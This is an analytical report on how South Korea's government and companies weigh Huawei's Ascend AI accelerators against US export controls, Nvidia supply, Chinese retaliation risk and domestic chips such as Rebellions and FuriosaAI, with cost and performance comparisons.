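The president's advisers also worry about depending on the United States. Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, warned in August 2026 that Washington could restrict exports of the best AI models at any time. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha cited US controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model that June. Ha proposed that South Korea keep developing its own AI, which does not support buying Chinese hardware.

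The National Intelligence Service (NIS) is not known to have commented on Ascend either.

Private companies do not need Seoul's permission to buy the chips, so they are free to do so while the government stays silent, but they bear the consequences alone. If BIS objected, a buyer could not point to an approval from its own government, and Seoul would have no decision to defend. A distributor might spend months training engineers and courting customers, only to have a ministry issue a circular that bars its product from the public sector. The government risks very little by staying silent as long as nobody announces a large purchase.

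### Licences for Korean factories in China

Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi. Industry estimates have put Xi'an at up to 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND output and Wuxi at a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. All three plants depend on American machines and spare parts, and BIS decides which of these they can receive.

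When BIS restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, it gave the two Korean companies a one-year exemption. A year later it made them "validated end users", which let suppliers ship approved equipment to the companies' Chinese plants indefinitely without a licence for each delivery. On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Commerce Department called the earlier arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and replaced it with annual licences that limit quantities. The US government approved the 2026 licences in the last days of 2025.

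SK Hynix was still negotiating the 2027 licence for its Dalian plant in early November 2026 and appears not to have received it by early December. That licence would only keep the plant running. The company had also applied for machines to fill empty space there, and executives of its American subsidiary, Solidigm, had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the executives that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand production.

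SK Hynix offered a large investment in return for the licence, but did not get it. Solidigm had planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, partly with revenue from Dalian. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report of 4 December that Solidigm had given up its option on the land in Marcy. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the federal government for failing to remove obstacles to the project.

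Existing plants have done better than Kessler's position suggests. *Reuters* (Kommersant, 2026) relays an October report that Samsung and SK Hynix were modernizing their Chinese factories to make more advanced memory, and that Samsung said it was doing so in close contact with Washington. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, expects spending on equipment at the NAND plants to rise through 2027. BIS may be allowing replacement machines that are better than the old ones, or the companies may be buying more tools that contain no American technology. In either case, the companies still need BIS's goodwill every year.

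BIS also wrote the guidance on Ascend. If a Korean cloud company installed a SuperPod, Kessler could raise it at the next meeting about Dalian or Xi'an, and the annual licences would give him regular chances to do so. There is no public evidence that any US official has linked the two subjects. But the possibility gives Samsung and SK Hynix a reason to avoid Ascend in their own data centres, and perhaps to hope that other Korean companies avoid it too, because a cloud company's choice of the cheaper computer might harm SK Hynix's business in Dalian.

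### Limits on Korean memory and chipmaking

The December 2024 US controls on HBM for China also cover memory made in South Korea with American technology. They apply to stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of stack area, a limit that BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore need a US licence, or one of the rule's narrow exceptions, to sell HBM to a Chinese chip designer, and a licence for sales to Huawei would be very unlikely.

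Korean HBM has reached China despite US export controls. A report of 4 November 2026 on DIGITIMES's *Huawei* page describes "decoy processors" that take Samsung and SK Hynix memory into China's AI chip industry through a loophole. The controls treat a loose memory stack differently from one already packaged with a processor. An exporter can apparently package the memory with a cheap processor and ship it legally, and the buyer can then discard the processor and keep the HBM. If BIS closes the loophole, Korean memory makers will have to check more carefully who their customers sell to. If some of that memory is inside the Ascend chips that Huawei offers in Seoul, a Korean buyer would be importing Korean memory that US rules were supposed to keep from Huawei.

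Korean memory can also reach China legally, because Nvidia's H200 contains HBM and Washington can let Nvidia sell the chip there. This gives the memory makers a commercial interest in Nvidia's success that has little to do with diplomacy. Huawei, meanwhile, is becoming their competitor. *Huawei, Kioxia challenge Samsung, SK hynix’s HBM dominance* (Jie, 2026) reports that Huawei's development of HBM threatens the position of Samsung and SK Hynix. SK Hynix would probably lose a sale if an Ascend chip were sold in Korea in place of an Nvidia chip.

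American rules also affect the chips that Korean factories make for other companies. Samsung's contract manufacturing business and Korean packaging companies had used a fast track for orders from chip designers in third countries, under which BIS accepted an approved packaging company's confirmation of what a chip was. The BIS rule of November 2026 sharply narrowed this fast track to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies abroad, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Korean companies face the extra delay even though South Korea was not the target.

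### The technology agreement and the Nvidia chips

The United States and South Korea signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal on 29 October 2025, during President Trump's visit for the Asia-Pacific summit. It covers AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, space and 6G mobile networks. On AI, the two governments intend to promote exports of each other's hardware, models and software, and cooperate to protect sensitive technology.

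That language favours cooperation on export controls but doesn't settle how Seoul should treat Ascend. The memorandum is not legally binding, does not name Huawei or list forbidden suppliers, and does not commit Seoul to enforcing BIS guidance in South Korea. An American official could fairly argue that buying a Chinese SuperPod goes against its spirit, since its aim is to spread American and Korean AI systems, but a Korean official could fairly reply that Seoul never promised to police private purchases.

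The wider trade settlement gives Washington more to bargain with. South Korea has promised $200 billion of strategic investment in the United States, plus $150 billion for shipbuilding, in return for lower tariffs. At the October 2026 audit, the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, insisted that the $200 billion would go to projects that serve the national interest and make commercial sense, according to 박, 권 and 황 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 알래스카 LNG부터 '호남 반도체'까지…與野 충돌[종합]*. Lawmakers doubted that a gas project in Alaska would qualify. With more arguments like these ahead, the government has little reason to start a dispute over a Chinese computer.

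Two days after the technology agreement, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea over several years. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group were to get up to about 50,000 each, and the internet company Naver about 60,000. There seems to be no public count of how many had arrived by December 2026. The government had separately arranged to buy about 13,000 GPUs with its 2025 budget, and some reports on Korean deliveries may mix the two programmes.

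Huawei could not have matched the order for 260,000 Nvidia Blackwells. If one Ascend chip does about a third of the work of a Blackwell, as SemiAnalysis estimated, replacing them would take about 780,000 Ascend chips, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 950DT output for 2026. The government and the largest companies could therefore use Ascend only to supplement Nvidia, and they would be risking their larger supply of Nvidia chips to do so.

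Nothing in the public announcement stops a Korean customer from buying other accelerators. The danger is that US licensing policy could change before Nvidia delivers the last of the chips. South Korea is outside the licence requirements of November 2026, and Seoul will want to stay outside them. But John Lee notes that Korean companies have investments in the affected countries, so they may gain less from this than the government hopes.

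### What China could take away

South Korea exported about $142 billion of semiconductors in 2024. Roughly a third, or $47 billion, went directly to mainland China, and nearly a fifth went to Hong Kong, with much of that continuing to the mainland. The United States bought less than a tenth directly, though many Korean memory chips reach American customers inside servers assembled in other countries.

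Huawei Korea's 2024 revenue was 208.4 billion won, or about $150 million, according to FnNews. Korean chip sales to mainland China were about 300 times larger. Beijing would probably care more about a public Korean ban, which other countries might copy, than about Huawei's lost sales.

China has punished Korean companies for their government's decisions before. In 2016 Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system, THAAD, and the retailer Lotte gave up a golf course for the site. Chinese authorities then closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, citing fire safety, and the company eventually sold the business. Travel agencies stopped selling group tours to Korea. The number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. Beijing never formally acknowledged a sanctions campaign, which made it hard for Seoul to challenge.

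A more recent case resembles Ascend more closely, because China punished cooperation with an American measure, much as it has threatened to do over the Ascend guidance. In October 2025 it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, saying they had helped a US government investigation of Chinese shipping. In November, after a truce with Washington, it suspended the sanctions for a year.

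Korean chip exports are harder for China to use as leverage. During the THAAD dispute, China targeted Korean shops, tourism and entertainment but largely spared memory chips, which its own electronics factories needed. This protection will weaken as Chinese memory makers improve. Samsung and SK Hynix are reportedly seeking patent licences from YMTC, China's leading NAND manufacturer, for a way of bonding wafers together. According to Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, a draft Chinese rule would require government approval to export this technology. The rule would not cover finished chips or drives, but it could let Beijing delay a Korean company's next generation of memory, just as Washington can delay machines for the company's factories.

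China also courts Korean companies. After the dispute over Dalian became public, the Global Times told Korean chipmakers to resist US pressure and wrote that Washington's policy left Korea "to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost". In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, James Jungbok Lee (2026) accepts that Beijing wants to separate Seoul from Washington but thinks the complaint has some merit. Lee argues that the United States is asking Korean companies to invest in America while restricting the plants in China that help pay for it. The New York project collapsed two days after Lee's article appeared, which strengthens the point.

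Korea's interests in China give the government a reason to stay silent rather than announce a ban on Ascend, and to let any refusal look like an ordinary commercial choice. They don't give Korean companies a reason to buy it. China has not publicly asked Seoul to let Huawei sell accelerators, and ordering a SuperPod would bring Korean companies no obvious benefit at their plants in Xi'an or Wuxi.

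### Rules that could exclude Ascend without a ban

The South Korean government could use existing rules to keep Ascend out of much of the market. These rules apply most directly to public-sector customers and don't need to name Huawei.

To serve public institutions, cloud providers have needed a certificate under the Cloud Security Assurance Program, which the Korea Internet & Security Agency runs for the science ministry. Examiners check, among other things, where a provider keeps data, how it separates public customers from others and who can administer the system. Microsoft, Google and Amazon obtained the lowest of the three certificate grades between December 2024 and April 2025, after the government relaxed a requirement for physically separate equipment. A Korean provider could presumably keep its certificate if it used Ascend only for private customers in a separate facility. If it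 wanted to run public services on the chips, the examiners could ask about Huawei's remote maintenance and software updates, and a slow or unfavourable decision would in effect block that use.

**Security review.** The NIS checks the security of network and security equipment that public institutions install. An accelerator is neither, so the review might not apply to a single Ascend card. A SuperPod comes with switches and often with Huawei storage, so the agency could review it. Political feeling would make a lenient review difficult. In October 2026, a controversy broke out when it emerged that a Chinese company had made about 16 per cent of the army's video-conferencing equipment (Kim, 2026, *‘China phobia’ spreads from Huawei to the military*). The review does not cover private companies. Huawei Korea says LG and Samsung use large amounts of its storage equipment and Kakao uses its power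 systems, according to 방, and the government has not stopped them.

The **national AI computing centre** is a public-private project in Haenam, in the south-west. A consortium led by Samsung SDS was the only bidder in October 2025, and the plan called for 15,000 advanced accelerators by 2028. Two earlier tenders had drawn no bids, partly because the government wanted a majority stake and wanted Korean chips to make up half of the accelerators by 2030. It dropped both demands, so the consortium, which also includes Naver, Kakao and KT, has some freedom to choose its hardware. But Samsung needs American licences for its Xi'an plant and supplies Nvidia, so it would be a surprising first customer for Huawei. The government could also specify Nvidia and Korean chips in its own orders.

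Seoul finances Korean designers of accelerator chips through research programmes, trial projects and a 150 trillion won National Growth Fund for strategic industries. It can also use subsidies to steer public customers who want an alternative to Nvidia towards these companies, which would make Huawei's offer of a "second option" less appealing. This is the easiest policy for Seoul to defend in Beijing, because China also supports its own chipmakers.

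The government could also attach security conditions to tax benefits for private data centres and to a proposed exemption from grid review, though there is no sign that it plans to. It wants 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2029 and 550 trillion won of private investment. Bae told the closing audit session that AI data centres already receive tax benefits as a strategic technology, except those that rent out their space, and promised to discuss extending the benefits. The ministry has proposed exempting data centres of up to about 100 megawatts outside the Seoul region from a review of their effect on the power grid. One 1,024-chip SuperPod would use about 1.6 megawatts, a small part of a 100-megawatt site's capacity.

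South Korea's treatment of DeepSeek shows how fast these instruments can work. According to Seong, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *S. Korea ministries restrict DeepSeek's AI service usage*, several ministries restricted their staff's use of the Chinese company's AI service in early February 2025 over data protection. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* reports that the privacy regulator had downloads of the app suspended later that month, saying that DeepSeek was not open about passing data to third parties. The website stayed accessible, and Seoul, which had acted under its own law, let the app return in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Ascend is harder to fit into this pattern, because a chip in a Korean data centre need not send data to China, and BIS's complaint is about how Huawei made the chip.

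### Open alignment or company choice

Kim Jang-gyeom made the argument for alignment most directly in the 2025 audit. Kim said the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan had moved against Huawei's network equipment, and that if this was the global trend, Korea should consider a phase-out too. The argument is in one way stronger for accelerators, because an Ascend purchase may harm companies that had no part in it. A small cloud operator with few American suppliers might accept the risk of a BIS investigation without considering what the purchase could do to SK Hynix's licence or Korea's access to Nvidia chips. Governments usually step in when one company's deal puts others at risk. A clear statement from Seoul would also spare distributors the expense of building a business that the government might later shut down.

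It is much less clear what the government would get in return. Malaysia backed away from Ascend and still faced new American licence requirements. SK Hynix offered $45 billion of investment and still did not get its machines for Dalian. If Seoul declared against Ascend, it might win some gratitude in Washington, but it would use up a concession it could trade for something specific, such as multi-year licences. The declaration would also give Beijing a formal act to retaliate against.

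Seoul has more often defended companies' freedom to make their own decisions. It did so in the long dispute over LG Uplus, and again in May 2023, after China barred the American memory maker Micron from important infrastructure. Washington had reportedly asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over Micron's Chinese customers, and a vice industry minister replied that the companies would judge for themselves. In October 2026, Kim Jung-kwan took a similar position on the south-western chip cluster, saying that companies that found the infrastructure inadequate did not have to move there. Huawei stands to benefit from this approach, and the Global Times supports a version of it in which companies actively resist American demands.

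Leaving the choice to companies works well when they bear the consequences and know the rules. Korean companies know BIS's view of Ascend but not their own government's, and the largest have so much at stake in the United States that they hardly have a choice. The approach therefore mainly gives a choice to smaller buyers. If one of them announced a SuperPod, Seoul would have to decide quickly whether to defend the purchase while BIS held the licence applications for Korean factories in China.

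The government could reduce that risk without a declaration. It could tell companies privately, through the industry ministry's dialogue, that it would not intercede with BIS for Ascend buyers. For public contracts, it could require every supplier to show that its hardware complies with the export laws of the countries whose technology it contains. Huawei would struggle to meet that condition, and Beijing would probably recognize its purpose. But Beijing would have less to object to than if a Korean rule cited the American guidance. Private data centres would remain free to buy Ascend hardware.

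## How Korean firms weigh Huawei against Nvidia and Korean chips

Huawei's main selling point in South Korea is price. According to TrendForce, citing ETNews, Huawei claims that the Ascend 950PR delivers about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 at about a quarter of the cost. Together, these figures would mean about 11.5 times as much performance for the same money (2.87 ÷ 0.25).

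Comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's H20 is of little use to Korean buyers. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and kept it slow enough to stay within the US export limits of the time. Korean companies can order Nvidia's much faster chips, so they need to know how Huawei's compare with those.

### What "2.87 times the H20" measures

The figure dates from the March 2026 launch of the Atlas 350, a plug-in card with one Ascend 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* links it to the card's speed with four-bit numbers, 1,560 trillion operations a second, but the H20 has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so that cannot be a like-for-like comparison. The figure fits the chips' 16-bit speeds much better. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who keeps public notes on AI hardware, lists 425 trillion operations a second for the Atlas 350, which is 2.87 times the 148 trillion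 in Nvidia's specification for the H20. Huawei's "inference performance" therefore most likely compares peak speeds from data sheets, not how fast the chips answer users.

The H20 leads the Atlas 350 in memory bandwidth by almost exactly the margin Huawei claims for its own card. It reads 4 terabytes a second, 2.86 times the Atlas 350's 1.4. The Atlas 350 could approach its claimed lead when processing a prompt (prefill), but the H20 could be nearly three times as fast when writing the answer (decode). A company whose chatbot writes long answers might therefore get less from the Atlas 350 than from the H20.

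The claim that the 950PR costs a quarter as much as the H20 is also doubtful. A Reuters report carried by RTHK (2026) gave the 950PR's price in China as 50,000 to 70,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $10,000). If that were a quarter of the H20's price, an H20 would cost $28,000 to $40,000. Press reports in 2024 put it at $12,000 to $15,000, which would make the 950PR about half to four-fifths as expensive. Huawei may have used a later price, from when H20s were scarce, and it has not announced a Korean price for its own chip. In ETNews's own analysis, 권 more cautiously expected Huawei to advertise less than half the price of Nvidia's accelerators.

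### The 950 against chips Koreans can order

The table compares the two Huawei chips, as used in products Huawei sells, with Nvidia's H20 and two Nvidia chips available in South Korea. The 950DT's assumed price and the B300's price, four-bit speed and bandwidth come from Epoch AI. The other 950DT figures come from Huawei's page for the Atlas 650E, an air-cooled server with eight of the chips. The other Nvidia figures, except for prices, are Nvidia's own specifications.

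| | Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350) | Ascend 950DT (Atlas 650E) | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit speed, PFLOPS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.98 | about 4.5 |
| Four-bit speed, PFLOPS | 1.56 | 1.56 | none | none | 13.5 |
| Memory | 112 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Maximum power | 600 W | 1,800 W, including a share of the server | 400 W | 700 W | up to 1,400 W |
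| Price | $7,000–10,000 in China | $20,000, assumed | $12,000–15,000 in 2024 | tens of thousands of dollars | about $40,000 |

Both Huawei products are slower than the chips the company announced in 2025. According to Lockwood's notes, which draw on a Huawei white paper, Huawei sorts the 950DT into three grades with 36, 32 or 28 working cores, and the Atlas 650E's speed matches the lowest. Chipmakers commonly sort chips this way so they can sell those with a few defective cores. Epoch AI calculated from the announced speed that a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950 with four-bit numbers. The B300 is nearly 8.7 times as fast as the grade in the Atlas 650E. The lower grade does not help a buyer with US export law either, since its TPP is still about 6,800, above the 4,800 threshold.

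The 950PR's 11.5-fold advantage disappears against the B300. At the Chinese price, the 950PR delivers between 70 and 100 per cent of the B300's eight-bit speed per dollar. With four-bit numbers, which companies increasingly use for inference, it delivers roughly half the B300's speed per dollar.

Huawei does better with the 950DT in work that depends on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes the chip is priced at $20,000, half the price of a B300, and it has half the bandwidth, so the two offer equal bandwidth per dollar. This result depends heavily on the assumed price, and nobody has published an authoritative one. At $15,000, the 950DT would offer a third more bandwidth per dollar than the B300. Unlike the comparison with the H20, this one would give a Korean buyer with a lot of decode work a commercial reason to ask Huawei for a quotation.

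### Moving software from CUDA to CANN

Nvidia's customers program its chips through CUDA, a collection of tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has developed for nearly twenty years. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. Most AI developers use CUDA or CANN indirectly, by writing in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls CUDA routines on an Nvidia chip and, through an adapter, CANN routines on an Ascend chip.

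The work needed to switch to Ascend depends on how much of its own code a company has written below the framework level. A company that runs a popular open model with standard software may need only a new installation and some tests. A company that has written its own kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on the chip, must rewrite them for Ascend. Its engineers then have to check that the model still gives the same answers, find any operations that CANN handles slowly, and retune the system for a different memory layout.

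Huawei has made it easier for developers to move from CUDA to Ascend. Wccftech describes CANN Next, the newest version of Huawei's Ascend software, as an attempt to make developers feel they are writing CUDA while the software adapts the work to Ascend. According to Reuters (2026), Chinese technology companies were much happier with the 950PR than with earlier Ascend chips because of its response speed and better compatibility with CUDA. In autumn 2026 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published programming tools for Ascend that it had made with Huawei. The Korean news site Wikitree reported that these tools correspond one to one with DeepSeek's tools for Nvidia chips, but that the release included no performance comparison with Nvidia.

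This is good evidence that large companies can make Ascend work, but US controls kept Nvidia's best chips from these companies, so they had little choice but to pay for the change of software. A Korean company can avoid that cost by staying with Nvidia. Epoch AI still considers CANN far less mature than CUDA and expects Ascend chips to achieve a smaller share of their peak speed in practice. If a B300 and a 950DT were equal on paper but reached, say, 50 and 35 per cent of their peak speeds respectively, the hardware cost of each answer would be 43 per cent higher on the 950DT.

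The programming cost hardly changes with the size of the order, which puts small buyers at a disadvantage. If ten engineers, each costing $150,000 a year, need six months to move a company's models, the bill is $750,000. That is minor next to the price of a SuperPod, but more than four times the assumed price of the eight chips in an Atlas 650E. A small company could sensibly consider Ascend only if it ran models that someone else had already adapted.

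### Electricity and cooling

An Atlas 650E draws up to 14.5 kilowatts, about as much as Nvidia's server with eight B300s. For work limited by memory bandwidth, a customer needs two Huawei servers to match one from Nvidia, which adds about 15 kilowatts at full load, or about 657,000 kilowatt-hours over five years of continuous use. At an illustrative price of 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $79,000, a quarter of the assumed price of the sixteen Ascend chips. This excludes any extra cooling. For work limited by four-bit arithmetic, the customer would need nearly nine Huawei servers, which would draw around 125 kilowatts.

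The bill may matter less to operators than how much power they can get from the grid. South Korea is short of electricity for data centres, and an operator with a fixed supply has less computing power to sell if it installs less efficient chips. Nvidia's chips are also quickly becoming more efficient. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300.

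Air cooling lets a customer install the Atlas 650E without new pipework, but many older server rooms supply less than 10 kilowatts to a whole cabinet. An operator would also have to learn how the machines behave under load. Naver Cloud has found that a cluster of GPUs can briefly draw 1.5 to 2 times its rated power when all the chips start work together, according to an interview in *네이버클라우드 "아시아 대표 AI 팩토리 기업 도약…글로벌 공략 박차"* (한, 2026). The company designs its power supply using ten years of its own measurements on Nvidia hardware. No Korean operator is known to have comparable records for Ascend.

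### Dependence on Huawei and its supply

Nvidia's customers are locked in too, mainly by Nvidia's CUDA software and chip-to-chip links. But they can buy Nvidia servers from many manufacturers, rent the same chips from almost any large cloud, and hire engineers who already know the software. An Ascend customer would rely on Huawei and its two reported distributors for all of this. Forrester found that Huawei's products can run independently but work best together, so a customer that starts with accelerators has reasons to add Huawei's storage and switches.

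Huawei has released CANN as open source and published the specifications of UnifiedBus. In principle, other companies could maintain the software or build compatible equipment, but this would protect a Korean buyer only once some did so in Korea.

Ascend servers would also be difficult to resell. A company that no longer needs its Nvidia servers can sell them to another operator, which is why lenders accept them as collateral. Anyone in Korea who bought a used Ascend server would face the same BIS warning as the first owner. A cautious buyer would therefore assume that Ascend servers will have little resale value, which reduces the saving from buying them.

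권 thought the shortage of accelerators would help Huawei, and quoted an industry source who described a widespread fear that companies unable to get chips quickly would fall behind. Such a company might prefer a slower machine this year to a better one next year. But Huawei is also short of chips. It planned to make about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, and by April bulk orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had pushed the price up by 20 per cent in a few weeks, according to The Information. Later that month Reuters reported another rush of orders after DeepSeek released its V4 model, which runs on Huawei's chips. Lockwood's notes also cite a Reuters report that Huawei would not expand abroad "in a fully fledged way" because of demand at home.

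A Korean customer should therefore ask for a delivery date with compensation for delays, a commitment on spare parts, and information about the next model. Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and the 960 generation has about twice the computing speed. A 950DT system delivered in December 2026 could be out of date within months, so the customer has a strong argument for a discount or for waiting.

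### How small a risk is enough to deter

The legal risk can outweigh all of these costs. A firm breaks even on buying Huawei when the probability of losing US supply equals the saving from the purchase divided by the loss from being cut off.

A company that would save $30 million on a Huawei cluster but lose $1 billion if sanctions cut off its US supplies breaks even when the chance of sanctions is 3 per cent. If it thinks the chance is higher, it should not buy. Subtracting software and electricity costs from the saving lowers the break-even chance. The table shows this calculation for a large group and a start-up. All amounts are illustrative.

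| | Large group | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on the purchase | $30 million | $800,000 |
| Moving software, extra electricity | $6 million | $300,000 |
| Net saving | $24 million | $500,000 |
| Loss if US supply stops | $1 billion | $4 million |
| Break-even probability | 2.4% | 12.5% |

The start-up can accept about five times as much risk as the large group, even though software costs use up a larger share of its saving. The large group would save money on only one cluster, but its losses could extend to every business it has that uses American goods, including factories and phones that have nothing to do with Ascend. The start-up has little to lose besides the cluster. It is also a less obvious target, although BIS has not promised to ignore small companies.

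Many Korean AI start-ups do not fit this description, because they rent servers from Amazon, build on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and hope for American investors or customers. If losing these suppliers and prospects would destroy a company worth $20 million, the break-even probability falls to 2.5 per cent, about the same as for the large group. Small companies that run open models on their own hardware for Korean or Chinese customers have the most freedom to buy Ascend.

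There is no known BIS case against an Ascend user, so nobody can estimate the probability of sanctions with much confidence. A manager who cannot tell whether the risk is 0.5 or 5 per cent will probably look at the size of the loss first. Huawei could change the calculation with a much larger discount, but not easily. At a 10 per cent risk, the large group would need a net saving of $100 million, more than three times the saving in the example. If the system would otherwise cost less than $100 million, even getting it free would not save the group enough.

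### What Korean companies have said and done

None of the eight large Korean technology companies in the table below appears to have said publicly whether it would buy Ascend. The middle column lists what each company has said or done about accelerators, or what Huawei has said about the company. The right-hand column lists business ties that would give each company reason to be cautious, though this is an inference and the companies have not said so themselves.

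| Company | Statements and actions | Ties that suggest caution |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Runs Nvidia GPUs, including H200s; has tested FuriosaAI chips | Planned $1 billion investment by Nvidia |
| Kakao | Uses Huawei power equipment, according to Huawei | Partnership with OpenAI |
| NHN Cloud | Has built systems with Korean accelerators | Runs Nvidia GPUs for the government |
| KT | Its cloud arm rents out Rebellions chips | Partnership with Microsoft |
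| SK Telecom | Rents out its own GPU cluster, Haein | AWS data centre in Ulsan; sister company SK Hynix |
| LG Uplus | Uses Huawei network equipment | LG's partnership with Nvidia |
| Samsung SDS | Planned a FuriosaAI service for July 2026 | Resells OpenAI's business products; Samsung's plant in Xi'an |
| LG CNS | Is expanding services on Korean accelerators | LG's partnership with Nvidia |

Naver Cloud has the clearest commitment to Nvidia. In the interview with 한 in November 2026, its director Kim Byung-jun said the company was discussing a data-centre design with Nvidia for the upcoming Vera Rubin chips, covering power and cooling as well as computing. It has a contract with the investment company Brookfield for up to $9 billion of computing infrastructure, and it wants to grow from 55 megawatts to 200 by 2028. It is looking mainly for private customers abroad, and an Ascend cluster could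 put off the American ones. The cluster would also be awkward for a business in which Nvidia plans to invest.

Kim did not mention Huawei. Later that month, Huawei Korea's head, Winston Jiang, spoke of "meaningful progress" with Naver in 2026. According to 방, that remark concerned Huawei's consumer devices, so it is not evidence about accelerators.

Several other companies strengthened their ties with Nvidia in June 2026. After a visit by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced partnerships with SK Hynix, Naver and the industrial group Doosan, according to Wheatley's *Nvidia partners with South Korea's SK hynix, Naver and Doosan* (2026). ServerNews' *NVIDIA поможет SK hynix, Naver, Doosan, SK Telecom и LG расширить ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026) also lists SK Telecom and LG. Nvidia already planned to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea. No public evidence shows that any of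 the partnerships forbids buying Huawei chips.

SK Telecom already has a business to protect in its Haein computing cluster. In *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026), the company describes how Haein serves the government's project to develop Korean foundation models. SK Telecom has written its own software to divide the cluster among customers and manage their jobs. To add Ascend, the company would have to adapt that software and explain the Chinese hardware to the government.

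Kakao and LG Uplus are customers of Huawei, but that is weak evidence that they would buy its accelerators. The BIS guidance on AI chips does not cover the batteries and power systems Kakao bought, LG Uplus's base stations, or the storage that Samsung and LG companies use. These purchases show that large Korean companies will buy Chinese equipment when they consider the legal risk manageable, so distrust of Chinese products is probably not the only obstacle. Even so, 정 expected the burden of adopting Chinese technology to hinder Huawei.

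The two reported distributors, Hansol PNS and SK Shieldus, have said just as little, and neither appears to have confirmed a contract to sell Ascend accelerators. Hansol PNS has publicized its work for Huawei before. Venture Square's *Hansol PNS wins Huawei's 'Best Technology and Education Support Partner Award'* relays its announcement of a prize at Huawei Korea's 2025 partner summit for technical support and regular training. Those skills would help it sell Ascend, since customers would need help with CANN, but the announcement did not concern accelerators. Both companies could earn money from Huawei's storage and network products without delivering an Ascend chip, so a distribution agreement may be weak evidence of how much Ascend demand they expect.

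### Korean accelerators as the second option

Korean companies that want an alternative to Nvidia can already buy one at home. The two best-known Korean designers of data-centre accelerators are Rebellions and FuriosaAI, both start-ups that concentrate on inference. Their chips moved from government trials into commercial cloud services in spring 2026, according to *국산 클라우드-NPU 연합 생태계 본궤도…정부 육성정책 결실 맺나* (한, 2026). In April, the web-hosting company Gabia began renting out Rebellions' Atom-Max, with advice on adapting models. On 4 June, KT Cloud announced an Atom Plus service for public institutions, the first Korean accelerator service to obtain the government's cloud security certificate. Samsung SDS planned to offer FuriosaAI's second chip, Renegade, from July, letting customers choose between it and Nvidia GPUs for each job.

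FuriosaAI's Renegade card competes most directly with Huawei's Atlas 350. Renegade delivers about 0.5 PFLOPS with eight-bit numbers and has 48 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes a second. It uses 180 watts, less than a third of the Atlas 350's maximum. The Atlas 350 is about 1.6 times as fast in arithmetic and has more than twice as much memory, but slightly less bandwidth.

A customer would need nine Renegade cards or four Atlas 350s to hold a model that requires 400 gigabytes of memory. The Renegades would draw 1.6 kilowatts and the Huawei cards 2.4, and the Renegades would have more than twice the total memory bandwidth. But the customer would have to split the model across more cards, and the links between them could become the bottleneck. Rebellions has a larger design for such models, the Rebel-Quad, with 144 gigabytes of memory and twice the eight-bit speed Huawei announced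 for the 950DT. The cloud services that started in the spring used Rebellions' smaller Atom chips.

Switching from Nvidia's CUDA to chips from the Korean start-ups Rebellions or FuriosaAI takes much the same work as switching to Huawei's CANN, because each start-up has its own programming tools. Huawei's tools have far more users than either start-up's. Its systems are also larger, and it has an advantage in training, which neither start-up's current products target.

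The start-ups' advantage is legal and political. TSMC manufactures Renegade and SK Hynix supplies its memory, so the chip's origin is documented, and BIS does not presume that its production broke US law. A public institution can rent Rebellions chips from KT Cloud without arguing about Chinese equipment. For a large group with a break-even probability of 2 or 3 per cent, this advantage could be worth more than a lower price.

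Scale is the start-ups' main weakness. A three-year government programme that began in 2023 installed Korean accelerators with a combined 19.95 PFLOPS at Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud. On paper, three to six Atlas 650E servers would match that, depending on which number format the 19.95 PFLOPS figure uses. NHN Cloud built another 22 PFLOPS under a separate project. Customers tested the chips on services including translation for foreign workers and brain disease diagnosis, and some trials reportedly found them competitive with foreign GPUs. An industry source said the chips were ready for real services, but the companies needed substantial demand from public projects to grow.

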